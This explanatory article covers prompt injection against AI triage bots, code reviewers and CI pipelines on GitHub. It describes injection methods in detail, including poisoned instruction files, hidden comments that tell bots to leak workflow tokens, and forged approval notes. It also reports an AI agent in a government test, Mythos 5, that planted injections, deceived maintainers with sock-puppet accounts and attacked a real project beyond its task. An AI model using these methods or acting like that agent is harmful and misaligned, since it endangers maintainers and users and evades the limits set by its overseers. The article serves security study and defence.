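# Prompt injection by AI agents against automated reviewers, triage bots and pipelines

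## How one agent's output can become another agent's instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that responds to text with text. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator, the person or company that deployed it. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the text is in material the model reads while doing its job, such as a web page, a file or a bug report.

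Many language models now run as agents, programs in which the model chooses actions, such as running a command or posting a comment, and carries them out through software tools. Agents increasingly read what other agents have written. For example, an agent may sort bug reports that another agent filed, or review a change that another agent proposed to a program. The writing agent is the AI agent whose output contains an injection, whether somebody told it to attack or it chose to. The reading agent is the automated AI system that processes that output. A person can write the same injection, and much of what researchers know about reading agents comes from injections that people wrote.

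### Issues, pull requests and the programs that read them

Agents often read text written by other agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss their projects' code, much of it in public. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, suggest that arguably no other place has so many privileged agents reading so much untrusted text.

Each project is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. An issue is a note attached to the project. GitHub's *About issues* lists bug reports, ideas and tasks among the uses of issues, and the people who run the project, its maintainers, can sort issues with labels. On a public project, anyone with an account can normally open an issue. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which someone must approve before it is merged, or added to the project. GitHub's *About pull requests*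 describes a kind of conversation in which reviewers comment on particular lines, automated checks run, and a box on the page shows which reviews or checks are outstanding.

Much of this work is automated. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is a set of automated steps that test, build and publish software when a project changes. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, follows workflows, which are files where a maintainer specifies the steps to run and the event that triggers them. The steps run on a server called a runner. At the start of each job, which is a batch of steps, GitHub creates a workflow token, the credential that lets a pipeline step read or change the project. According to GitHub's documentation, the token works for only one repository and expires when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Someone who steals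 the token has only a short time to use it, but that can be long enough to alter the project's code if the maintainer gave the token that power.

Language models now have several roles in this process. A triage bot reads new bug reports and labels, routes or answers them. An automated reviewer comments on pull requests and may approve or reject them. Other agents work inside the pipeline with access to a command line. Coding agents write the changes themselves, often guided by an instruction file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

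Nakibly and Babo sort GitHub's documents by who writes them and whose agent reads them, since both matter for security. Maintainers write a project's front-page description and visitors' agents read it, so an attack placed there would mean the maintainers were attacking their own users. But strangers write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' agents read them with whatever credentials the maintainers have granted.

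### A bug report about a green button

Suppose the maintainer of a small recipe app project gets more bug reports than she can read, so she sets up a triage bot. The bot can only label each new issue as "crash", "appearance" or "question". She looks at crashes every morning and at everything else on Fridays.

A stranger notices that the Save button is the wrong shade of green and asks his coding agent to report this and get it fixed soon. The agent writes an accurate report, then adds a sentence telling whatever program sorts the issues to file this one under "crash".

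1. The stranger's agent opens the issue, and GitHub starts the project's labelling workflow.
2. The workflow takes the maintainer's standing instructions, which ask for one of the three labels, and pastes the title and body of the report underneath.
3. The model receives the result as one run of tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. Nothing in that run reliably separates the maintainer's orders from the stranger's report.
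4. The model produces an answer to the whole text. The text includes a direction to choose "crash", and in this case the answer is "crash".
5. A short script reads the answer and attaches the label.

On Monday morning the maintainer finds a report about a button in her list of crashes. The bot mislabeled it because the system wrongly assumed that a bug report could only supply facts for the bot to weigh. She can correct the label with one click.

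The bot can't ignore everything in the report that bears on the label, because it reads the report to choose the label. If the stranger had falsely written that the app crashes, the bot would have had bad information, which is an older and different problem. The sentence his agent added is an instruction to the bot. In ordinary English, though, information and instructions can be hard to tell apart. A remark that colour faults count as crashes in this project could be a mistaken claim about the project's rules or an order phrased as a claim, and no filter can remove every such remark and leave a usable bug report.

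Real projects have built similar workflows. The leading example in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is based on the issue labeller of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In their simplified version, the workflow pastes the title and body of each new issue beneath an instruction to choose labels, and a separate job then reads the labels from the model's answer and applies them. The settings let any GitHub user trigger the workflow. Wang and colleagues point out that a stranger can exploit the agent's output in two ways. The stranger's text may lead the agent to misuse its tools directly, or it may shape the answer that the agent passes to the next script. The recipe bot has no tools, so an attacker can exploit only its answer.

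### From SQL injection to indirect prompt injection

Security engineers had already seen a similar fault in programs that use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type part of a command where a name should go, and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the visitor's text as part of the command.

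In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the equivalent flaw in language models to OpenAI as "command injection". The phrase "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter the same month, but it caught on in September, when the programmer Willison (2022) proposed it as the obvious name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He was commenting on Riley Goodside's examples, in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation because the text contained an instruction to do so. Goodside then added a warning to his own instructions that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction in the text.

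Willison at first hoped to fix prompt injection the way SQL injection is fixed, by separating instructions from data. Four days after his first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then built. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expressed a similar view in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model "inherently confusable" and treats the risk as something to manage through design. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported the agency's fear that the comparison with SQL injection leads people to underrate prompt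 injection, which may be both worse and harder to counter.

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text the model will read. They showed that instructions on a web page, even ones the user could not see, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page on the user's behalf. They compared letting such a system read untrusted text to running untrusted code. The likely harms they listed included data theft, intrusion into other systems, slanted summaries, and injections that copy themselves from one system to the next.

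Current models do not obey every injected instruction. Nakibly and Babo collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them against five 2026 models, with each model acting as the agent under attack. Four of the models carried out none of the injected instructions. The smallest and fastest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight, wholly or in part, which gave it an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) of 19%. Luna's result matters because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a bot that must read every new issue. The test used simulated tools, took a single response from each model and gave the attacker no second try, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Since 2022, models have developed a real tendency to disregard injected instructions, but they still lack an equivalent of the separate channel that cured SQL injection.

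### What the bot can reach

The green button did no harm because the recipe bot could do so little. Suppose the maintainer is pleased with the bot and gives it more tasks.

She lets the bot answer simple questions, so it gains a tool for posting comments. A sentence in a bug report can now affect what the bot tells the public under the project's name. Then she gives the bot a command line on the runner so it can check whether reported crashes are real. Now a sentence in a bug report can cause the bot to run a stranger's commands on a machine that the project uses. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of code editors with built-in agents, describes this step as a move from content security to system security. A person can read and discard a bad answer from a model that only produces text, but an agent with a command line may have changed files before anyone looks.

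The runner also holds secrets, which may include the workflow token and the key to the paid AI service the bot depends on. If the bot can read a secret and post a comment, it can publish the secret. Finally, the maintainer allows the bot to fix small bugs, which requires a workflow token with permission to write to the code. Someone with no rights in the project can now use a bug report to change what the project's users install.

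The model and the sentence that misleads it have stayed the same throughout. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because it has authority and someone without authority gets it to act. The NCSC's rule for judging the risk is to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled the system's tools directly.

The danger can also grow without anyone changing the bot, which makes it easier to miss. Suppose a colleague adds a script that closes every issue labelled "question". The bot still only picks labels, but a sentence in a report can now hide a genuine crash by getting its issue closed. This is a simple chained injection, one whose effect passes through two or more automated systems before it does harm. Longer chains have done more damage. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which an injected issue led, through a project's shared build storage, to the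 unauthorised release of a software package.

A survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that careless combinations are fairly common. They ran an analysis tool over 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, about one for every 27 workflows. Of these flaws, 343 were previously unknown. The survey counted a flaw as exploitable if an outsider could exploit it by opening issues, commenting or submitting pull requests, without being able to edit the workflow itself.

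### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker may want the reading agent to take an action, disclose secrets, or give a false verdict. A defence against one of these may not prevent another.

An attacker can make an agent use its tools for the attacker's purposes, such as slipping a feature into the code. This requires an agent with suitable permissions, and the agent's actions often leave traces. Getting an agent to disclose secrets usually takes only a small action, such as copying a password or workflow token to somewhere the attacker can read it. The attacker then carries out the rest of the attack later without the agent, where monitoring of the agent won't detect it.

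A prompt injection can change an automated code reviewer's verdict even if the reviewer has no tools and can only answer "approve" or "reject". The consequences depend on how the project uses the verdict. They may be very small if a person reads it as one opinion among several, but if a script merges whatever the reviewer approves, controlling the verdict effectively gives an attacker write access.

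The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found fall into the same categories. Nineteen (44%) tried to steal secrets, sixteen (37%) to make the agent do a side job, and eight (19%) to forge a verdict. These shares are only a rough guide. Eleven of the sixteen side jobs were copies of one text that a single account posted in its own repositories as bait for any agent that worked there. If those copies count as one attack, theft of secrets makes up more than half of the total. The search also covered only text that GitHub's pages do not display to human readers, so it missed every injection in visible text.

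In the replay, GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, four of the nineteen attempts at theft, and none of the side jobs. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Sending a credential to a strange address has nothing to do with labelling an issue, whereas the agent was going to choose a label anyway. If it follows an order to choose a particular one, little in its answer shows that anything went wrong.

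### Automatic triggers

Many older text-based frauds work only if a person opens an attachment or believes a letter. An automated reading agent removes that step. GitHub's introduction to workflows gives the example of one that adds labels whenever someone creates a new issue. If a language model picks those labels, a stranger can put text in front of it by opening an issue, without a maintainer reading it first. The attacker chooses when to do this and can try again with different wording. Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive injections, which wait on a web page until a system fetches them, from active ones, which the attacker delivers, for instance by email to an automated assistant. An injection placed in an issue for a triage bot is active, and it reaches the model very quickly.

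A project can restrict who may start the agent, but few ready-made workflow components help with this. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 components that were listed or described as using AI, and found that 21 had explicit controls over who may invoke them. About 300 of the 1,033 did not use a language model, and excluding those raises the share from about 2% to at most 3%. A triage bot may not be able to use such a control anyway, because its purpose is to handle reports from strangers.

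GitHub does have one limit on automatic triggers. According to its documentation, actions a workflow takes with its own workflow token don't start another workflow, except for two kinds of event that exist for that purpose. The rule is meant to prevent accidental loops. It may also make it harder for an injection to spread from one bot to the next, but it doesn't stop the first issue, which comes from outside, from triggering a workflow.

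Many projects now depend on their agents following instructions in issues and comments, so they could not adopt a flat rule against it. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 pieces of hidden text on GitHub that were meant for AI systems, and two thirds of them, 1,519 in 178 projects, came from projects directing their own agents. Most of these were notes that agents used to coordinate with each other. One agent posts a note in a thread to claim a task, and the others read it and leave the task alone. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such notes among new issues and pull requests rose fivefold. Anyone who can comment can type a note in the same format. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real format, but they did not audit whether the agents check who wrote a note. A forger would presumably start by copying the 47 notes that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or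 a skipped check.

There are four main views on what to do. The first is to train the reading agent to follow its operator and ignore instructions in the material it reads. The second, which the NCSC favours, is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the reading agent can do when that happens. The third is to add checks before the agent's answer takes effect, such as further reviewers, detectors or human approval. The fourth is to restrain the writing agent so that it does not attack other systems, either on request or on its own initiative.

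## Recorded cases of AI agents attacking other AI systems

In 2026, two attacks on AI readers apparently came from AI agents, and people who dealt with each attack published accounts of it. In February and March, a GitHub account that claimed to be an AI agent attacked several public projects, two of which had AI readers. In July, a model that the British government was testing planted an injection in a stranger's project without being asked. As far as the published accounts show, no AI reader obeyed an injection, but the February and March attacker did a good deal of damage by older methods.

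### hackerbot-claw

The account hackerbot-claw was created on 20 February 2026. Its profile described an autonomous security research agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days, the account tried to run its own code in the pipelines of projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others.

Sharma (2026) wrote *hackerbot-claw*, a target-by-target account of the attacks, for StepSecurity, which sells protection for GitHub pipelines. Sharma wrote part of it while the attacks were still going on. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, was one of the targets. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes what Datadog's staff found in the company's logs.

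Their totals differ because Hamsen and colleagues counted what the account posted, while Sharma counted the projects in which the attack worked. Using an activity log that GitHub still supplied after the account had gone, Hamsen and colleagues found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Sharma reports in his summary that the attack worked in five of seven targets.

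Sharma's article also gives the number as at least four and, elsewhere, at least six, probably because he kept adding to the article as news came in. His list of results explains all three figures. The attacker's code certainly or probably ran in four projects. The fifth is Trivy, a widely used security scanner, whose takeover he described in an update. The sixth is RustPython, if one counts a command that the server started to run but could not finish.

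Sharma says there were at least 12 pull requests, but he identifies 16 by number, the same total Datadog gives. All 16 were in his seven projects. Both issues were in an eighth, Datadog's main repository, so if the two counts are right, the ninth can have received only comments.

### Two issues for Datadog's triage bot

Datadog keeps the code of its main product, a monitoring program rather than an AI agent, in a public repository called datadog-agent. When somebody opens an issue there, a workflow has Claude read it and decide which team should handle it. On the morning of 27 February, hackerbot-claw opened two issues about 15 minutes apart. One was titled as a feature request and the other as a crash report, and each contained an injection addressed to Claude.

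In one injection, the attacker told Claude to label every open issue in the project with hackerbot-claw's name. The other injection was an instruction to add hackerbot-claw to the file that lists who must review changes to each part of the code. Both also included a request for a short story about hackerbot-claw, to be placed where staff would read Claude's explanation of its choice. The attacker evidently knew some of Claude's standing instructions, because the injected text named particular rules for Claude to disregard.

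Claude refused both times. In one answer, it called the issue a malicious attempt to manipulate it and said it would continue with a proper triage. In the other, it noted an attempted injection and said it had ignored the attempt. Datadog's workflow passed a stranger's text to the model and relied on it to distinguish a report from an instruction, which it did in both cases.

If Claude had complied, the effects would have been minor. Maintainers would have had to remove a silly label from every open issue. The name meant for the review file did not belong to a valid GitHub user, so adding it would have given no one any rights. Hamsen and colleagues also found that the workflow could not access sensitive secrets or add code to the project.

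They also conclude that the workflow was not vulnerable to prompt injection, but two failed attempts cannot show that. The same article quotes an estimate from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, that an attacker who may try 100 times has a 21.7% chance of getting an injection through. They advise other projects to restrict the model's tools and keep secrets away from it, which would help whether or not the model follows an injected instruction.

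### An altered instruction file at ambient-code

The next day hackerbot-claw attacked the automated reviewer of the project ambient-code/platform. The reviewer was built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone could trigger it by opening a pull request. The workflow then fetched the contributor's version of the project and prompted Claude to read CLAUDE.md, the instruction file, before starting the review.

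An agent should trust an instruction file only because the maintainers wrote it. This workflow took the file from the pull request, so whoever opened the pull request could write it. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw replaced 109 lines of project documentation with instructions for Claude to add a notice to the project's front page, save that change to the project, and post a comment approving the pull request.

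Claude refused and opened its review by warning the maintainers about the file. A second pull request contained a subtler version of the instructions, written as the project's ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused again and advised the maintainers not to merge it, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

The workflow also limited Claude's tools. Claude could read issues and pull requests and post comments, but it could not change files or save anything to the project. It therefore could not have carried out two of hackerbot-claw's three instructions even if it had agreed to them. It did have the tool to post the false approval, and only its refusal prevented that.

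After the attack, someone at the project switched the workflow off. Claude had suggested in its review that any change to CLAUDE.md require a maintainer's approval, but that would not have helped by itself, because Claude read the altered file before anyone had approved it. If the workflow had loaded CLAUDE.md only from the project's own copy, Claude would not have received the contributor's version as its instructions.

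### The attacks that worked

hackerbot-claw did much better against ordinary scripts. Some of its targets ran code from a stranger's pull request while the project's own credentials were within reach. Others pasted the name of a file or of a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) into a command, which is the mistake behind SQL injection. Neither fault needs a language model anywhere in the target.

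| Project | What the workflow wrongly trusted | Outcome | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code in a stranger's pull request | The last two of six attempts ran, and the final one sent a workflow token with write permission to the attacker | Keep credentials away from strangers' code |
| Akri | A script in a stranger's pull request, which anyone could start with a comment | The script ran | Check who is asking before running anything |
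| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The name of a branch | The command probably ran, judging by a long delay in a step that should take milliseconds | Pass names as data, separately from the command |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The name of a file | The second attempt ran and added a harmless change on a new branch | Datadog passed names as data and let only members start the workflow |
| RustPython | The name of a branch | The server tried to run the command, which failed because of an encoding error | Pass names as data, separately from the command |
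| Trivy | Code in a stranger's pull request | The attacker stole a credential, and the project lost control of its repository | Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, removed the workflow |

At Datadog, the workflow token had permission to write to the code. Company-wide repository rules stopped the attacker from writing to the main branch, and staff found no critical secrets at risk. They merged a fix eleven hours after the first pull request. Sharma, who had only the public logs, could say only that the attack had likely worked, but Hamsen and colleagues confirm that it did.

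Trivy suffered far more damage. Nineteen minutes after the workflow ran, somebody used the stolen credential to post a boast on the project's front page. Whoever held the credential also made the repository private, deleted years of published releases, and put a suspicious file into Trivy's add-on for a popular code editor. Aqua Security removed the file and restored public access, but was still recovering the old releases when Sharma updated his article.

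Datadog's rules for its main branch also held, so Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection of the injections was the only defence that held seems too strong. The contrast between the models and the scripts is real, but it rests on four injections by one attacker against two bots that both ran Claude. The scripts also had well-known faults. According to its profile page, hackerbot-claw found its targets using a catalogue of 47 patterns of such faults.

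### How much a person directed

Neither account establishes how much of this an AI agent decided for itself. The record fits the profile page's description of a program that scanned projects, checked for faults and exploited them without help. When an attempt at Datadog failed, the attacker submitted a revised one within eighteen minutes, and at awesome-go the attacker reworked the same attack over eighteen hours. But a person using a coding agent could have produced the same record, and the profile page's description could be false. Hamsen and colleagues call the attacker an AI agent and conclude that autonomous agents can probe pipelines systematically, though in a caption they say only that it claimed to be an agent running Opus 4.5.

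It is also unclear who thought of attacking AI readers. The agent may have come across the two bots and worked out what to write to them, or its operator may have told it to look for such bots and supplied the wording. A person presumably controlled the cryptocurrency wallets, at least. This made little difference to the projects' maintainers, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether agents attack other agents unprompted. The British case is much better evidence on that question, because the testers had the agent's instructions and a record of its actions.

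### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in one AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. A 35-page technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises, gives the details.

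The test used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and found 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. However, most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

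The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could fetch tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended limits. But the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. These figures do not measure how often the models would do this in ordinary use, and AISI gives no estimate.

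In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a small, unrelated public project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* later identified the project as myNetwork. The agent decided to get malicious code into it, a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install. It created a GitHub account and opened a pull request that it presented as a fix for a crash.

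The agent then opened an issue that looked like a crash report and hid an injection in it for coding agents, according to a diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) describes. The injection told a triage agent to run a malicious script to reproduce the crash. The maintainer in the recipe example gave her bot a command line for this job, and a bot like hers would have had to assume that the steps in a bug report were safe to follow. A person, not a bot, ran the code, and did so in an isolated environment because they already suspected it. The agent briefly had access to that environment and got no further. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists a second hidden injection among the actions in the report's tables.

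The agent also left a message for the next AI agent, imitating a bot's notice that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. An agent that believed the notice would have mistaken a stranger's comment for the result of a review. This is close to the forgery that Nakibly and Babo feared when they found projects whose agents record approvals in comments that anyone can imitate. The message did not get the code merged. An agent can guard against this trick by checking the review's status in GitHub's own records.

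The agent directed most of its effort at people. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers. When someone warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

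AISI credits a maintainer who refused the code with stopping the attempt. According to SC Media, citing Reuters, the warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and the agent used its second account to discredit him. The sequence shown in the technical report's diagram lasted 34.5 hours. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed more than 212,000 messages, according to the news site The Record. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody's vigilance.

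One agent did get other AI agents to act on its text. It left public messages on GitHub offering to work with any agent attempting the same challenge, with directions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. It is debatable whether this was prompt injection, because the readers had the same task as the writer and may have taken the messages as help with their operator's orders, not as a replacement for them. Still, a stranger's public comment changed what an agent did, and none of the deliberate injections in either case had that effect.

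### What Mythos 5 understood

In its first account, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, the incident looks like a mistake about where the test ended.

In November, AISI's own researchers returned to the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then had the model continue from there, with a simulator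 in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four of the statements in the summary, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. It still attacked or prepared to attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

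So a simple mistake about the setting does not explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's stated reasons favour whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the view that he was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested.

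Mythos 5's most common argument that the maintainer was simulated was the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file. It cited the file in 90% of its answers, often because the file looked to it like bait for a prompt injection. The argument is weak, since a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. But it shows how an attacking agent may choose its targets, because a public instruction file is a fairly reliable sign that an AI agent reads the project. In one replay, the model noted in its reasoning that a real user was active in a GitHub discussion, decided that the scene was presumably staged, and considered putting an injection there in case an agent read the whole thread.

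This is better evidence about an attacking agent's reasons than anything available for hackerbot-claw, but it has weaknesses. The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. They suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of what it had to conclude along the way, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect. The replay was also a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it suspects that it is in one.

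They then tested whether other models behaved the same way as Mythos 5. In 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target, they recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figures were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The runs measured attempts to deliver malicious code, not prompt injection specifically, though the two occurred together in July.

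Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the low figures for the newer Anthropic models reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests. Those models more often remarked that they might be in a test of their alignment, that is, of whether they would behave as their developers intend. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought no real people were involved. However, AISI's separate report on that model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), quotes reasoning in which Astra wrongly declared that the rules of the exercise allowed such attacks.

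A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence of whether it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, in which OpenAI reports such statements in 0.76% of the model's traffic from real work inside the company. That share is small, but an agent that handles many tasks could still make many such statements.

### Other attacks, by authors unknown

AISI's disclosure was the third of its kind in three weeks. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into production systems, and Anthropic's had compromised three organisations during tests. The Record contrasts these with the AISI case, where the agent relied mainly on deceiving people. The two earlier cases are evidence that agents under test will attack outsiders, but they provide little evidence about attacks on AI systems that read what agents write.

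The best record of attacks on AI readers is Nakibly and Babo's list of 43 hidden injections on GitHub from October 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 24 were aimed at agents that the project itself ran: 17 at triage bots, five at agents inside a pipeline and two at code reviewers. Nine used the names of the target's own tools or output fields, so their creators had studied the workflow first, as hackerbot-claw's had at Datadog. Nineteen of the 43 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

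One of these appeared on 29 July, the day after AISI stopped its runs, in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A maintainer who opened the issue would have seen an ordinary bug report. A hidden comment told the bot that looks for duplicate reports to copy the workflow token to a place where a later step might publish it. The attack could work only if the bot treated text in an issue as an instruction from the project. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks, removing the hidden comments before the model read them stopped every attack.

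They could not tell whether agents or people wrote the injections. For the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account age at the time was 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old. When hackerbot-claw attacked Datadog, its account was a week old. The older accounts look more like those of people with established identities, perhaps researchers hunting for rewards, but an account's age doesn't show whether its owner has since let an agent post through it. The list includes neither hackerbot-claw's two issues nor the one Mythos 5 planted. It therefore misses the injections with the strongest evidence of an AI author, and cannot show how many of the other 43 had one.

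## Where code reviewers and triage bots are exposed

No AI reader is known to have obeyed hackerbot-claw's or Mythos 5's injections, but researchers who attack test copies of such systems succeed far more often. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tried eleven attack scenarios on five AI workflows, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of a coding agent. All five ran without waiting for a maintainer's approval. The program used for the tests, also called GitInject and released in June, creates a temporary GitHub project, installs a real AI workflow, submits an injection as a stranger would, and then inspects the project to see what happened.

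The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result. Six of the eleven scenarios used an instruction file and differ only in which provider's file the attacker supplied, so they are grouped in the first two rows of the table.

| Where the attacker put the text, and why | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, to steal a credential | Worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, failed on Opus 4.7 | Worked on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, failed on GPT-5.4 | Worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Not tried |
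| Instruction file, to hide a flaw from review | Worked on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, failed on Opus 4.7 | Worked on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, failed on GPT-5.4 | Worked on all three | Not tried |
| Pull request description, to steal a credential | Failed on all three | Worked on GPT-4o mini only | Failed on all three | Not tried |
| Pull request description, to hide a flaw from review | Failed on all three | Worked on GPT-4o mini only | Worked on 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, failed on 3.1 Pro | Not tried |
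| Issue, to steal a credential | Failed on all three | Not tried | Failed on all three | Failed on GPT-4o mini |
| Issue, to list the owner's private projects | Failed on all three | Not tried | Failed on all three | Worked on GPT-4o mini |
| Pull request description, to run up the owner's bill | Worked on Opus 4.7 | Worked on GPT-5 | Worked on 3.1 Pro | Worked on GPT-5 |

The researchers calculate that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate as high as 43%. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models than any in the table.

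In the last row's attack, the attacker submits the longest pull request description GitHub allows and gets the reviewer to answer at length. This cost the project's owner $1.11 per pull request in the test. When the model refused, the owner still paid $0.32 for it to read the description.

Running the attacks on real workflows greatly changed the results. Isbarov and colleagues gave three existing simulators 69 cases whose live outcome they already knew, including 14 successful attacks. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 and the other two missed all of them, because the simulated servers lacked the stored credentials and files that the attacks relied on. A simulator can also raise false alarms. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one suggestion was to plant instructions in an error message that a repair bot would read. The attack worked every time from the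 project owner's account, but the workflow never started from a stranger's account because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for.

### Titles, descriptions and comments

Most of these workflows rely on titles and comments being only data. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control, which exploits that assumption. It worked against agents from three companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

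Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review scans pull requests for security flaws. Guan put an injection in a pull request's title, and the agent ran his commands and published the project's credentials as if they were one of its findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action read an issue and comments containing an injection and leaked the key to its own AI service. GitHub's Copilot Agent followed instructions in a hidden comment, but only after a person assigned the issue to it, whereas the other two workflows started automatically.

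All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan, but their repairs were narrow:

- Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid $100 in November. It rated the flaw as critical, blocked one of the commands that the agent could run, and added to the security advice in its documentation.
- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. The agent kept the same tools.
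- GitHub first replied that this was a known issue that it could not reproduce. It paid $500 in March 2026 and classed the problem as a known limitation of the design.

Guan says that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published a security advisory or gave the flaw a CVE number, which automated scanners use to spot software with known flaws. A project that had pinned its workflow to an older version might therefore never learn that it was exposed.

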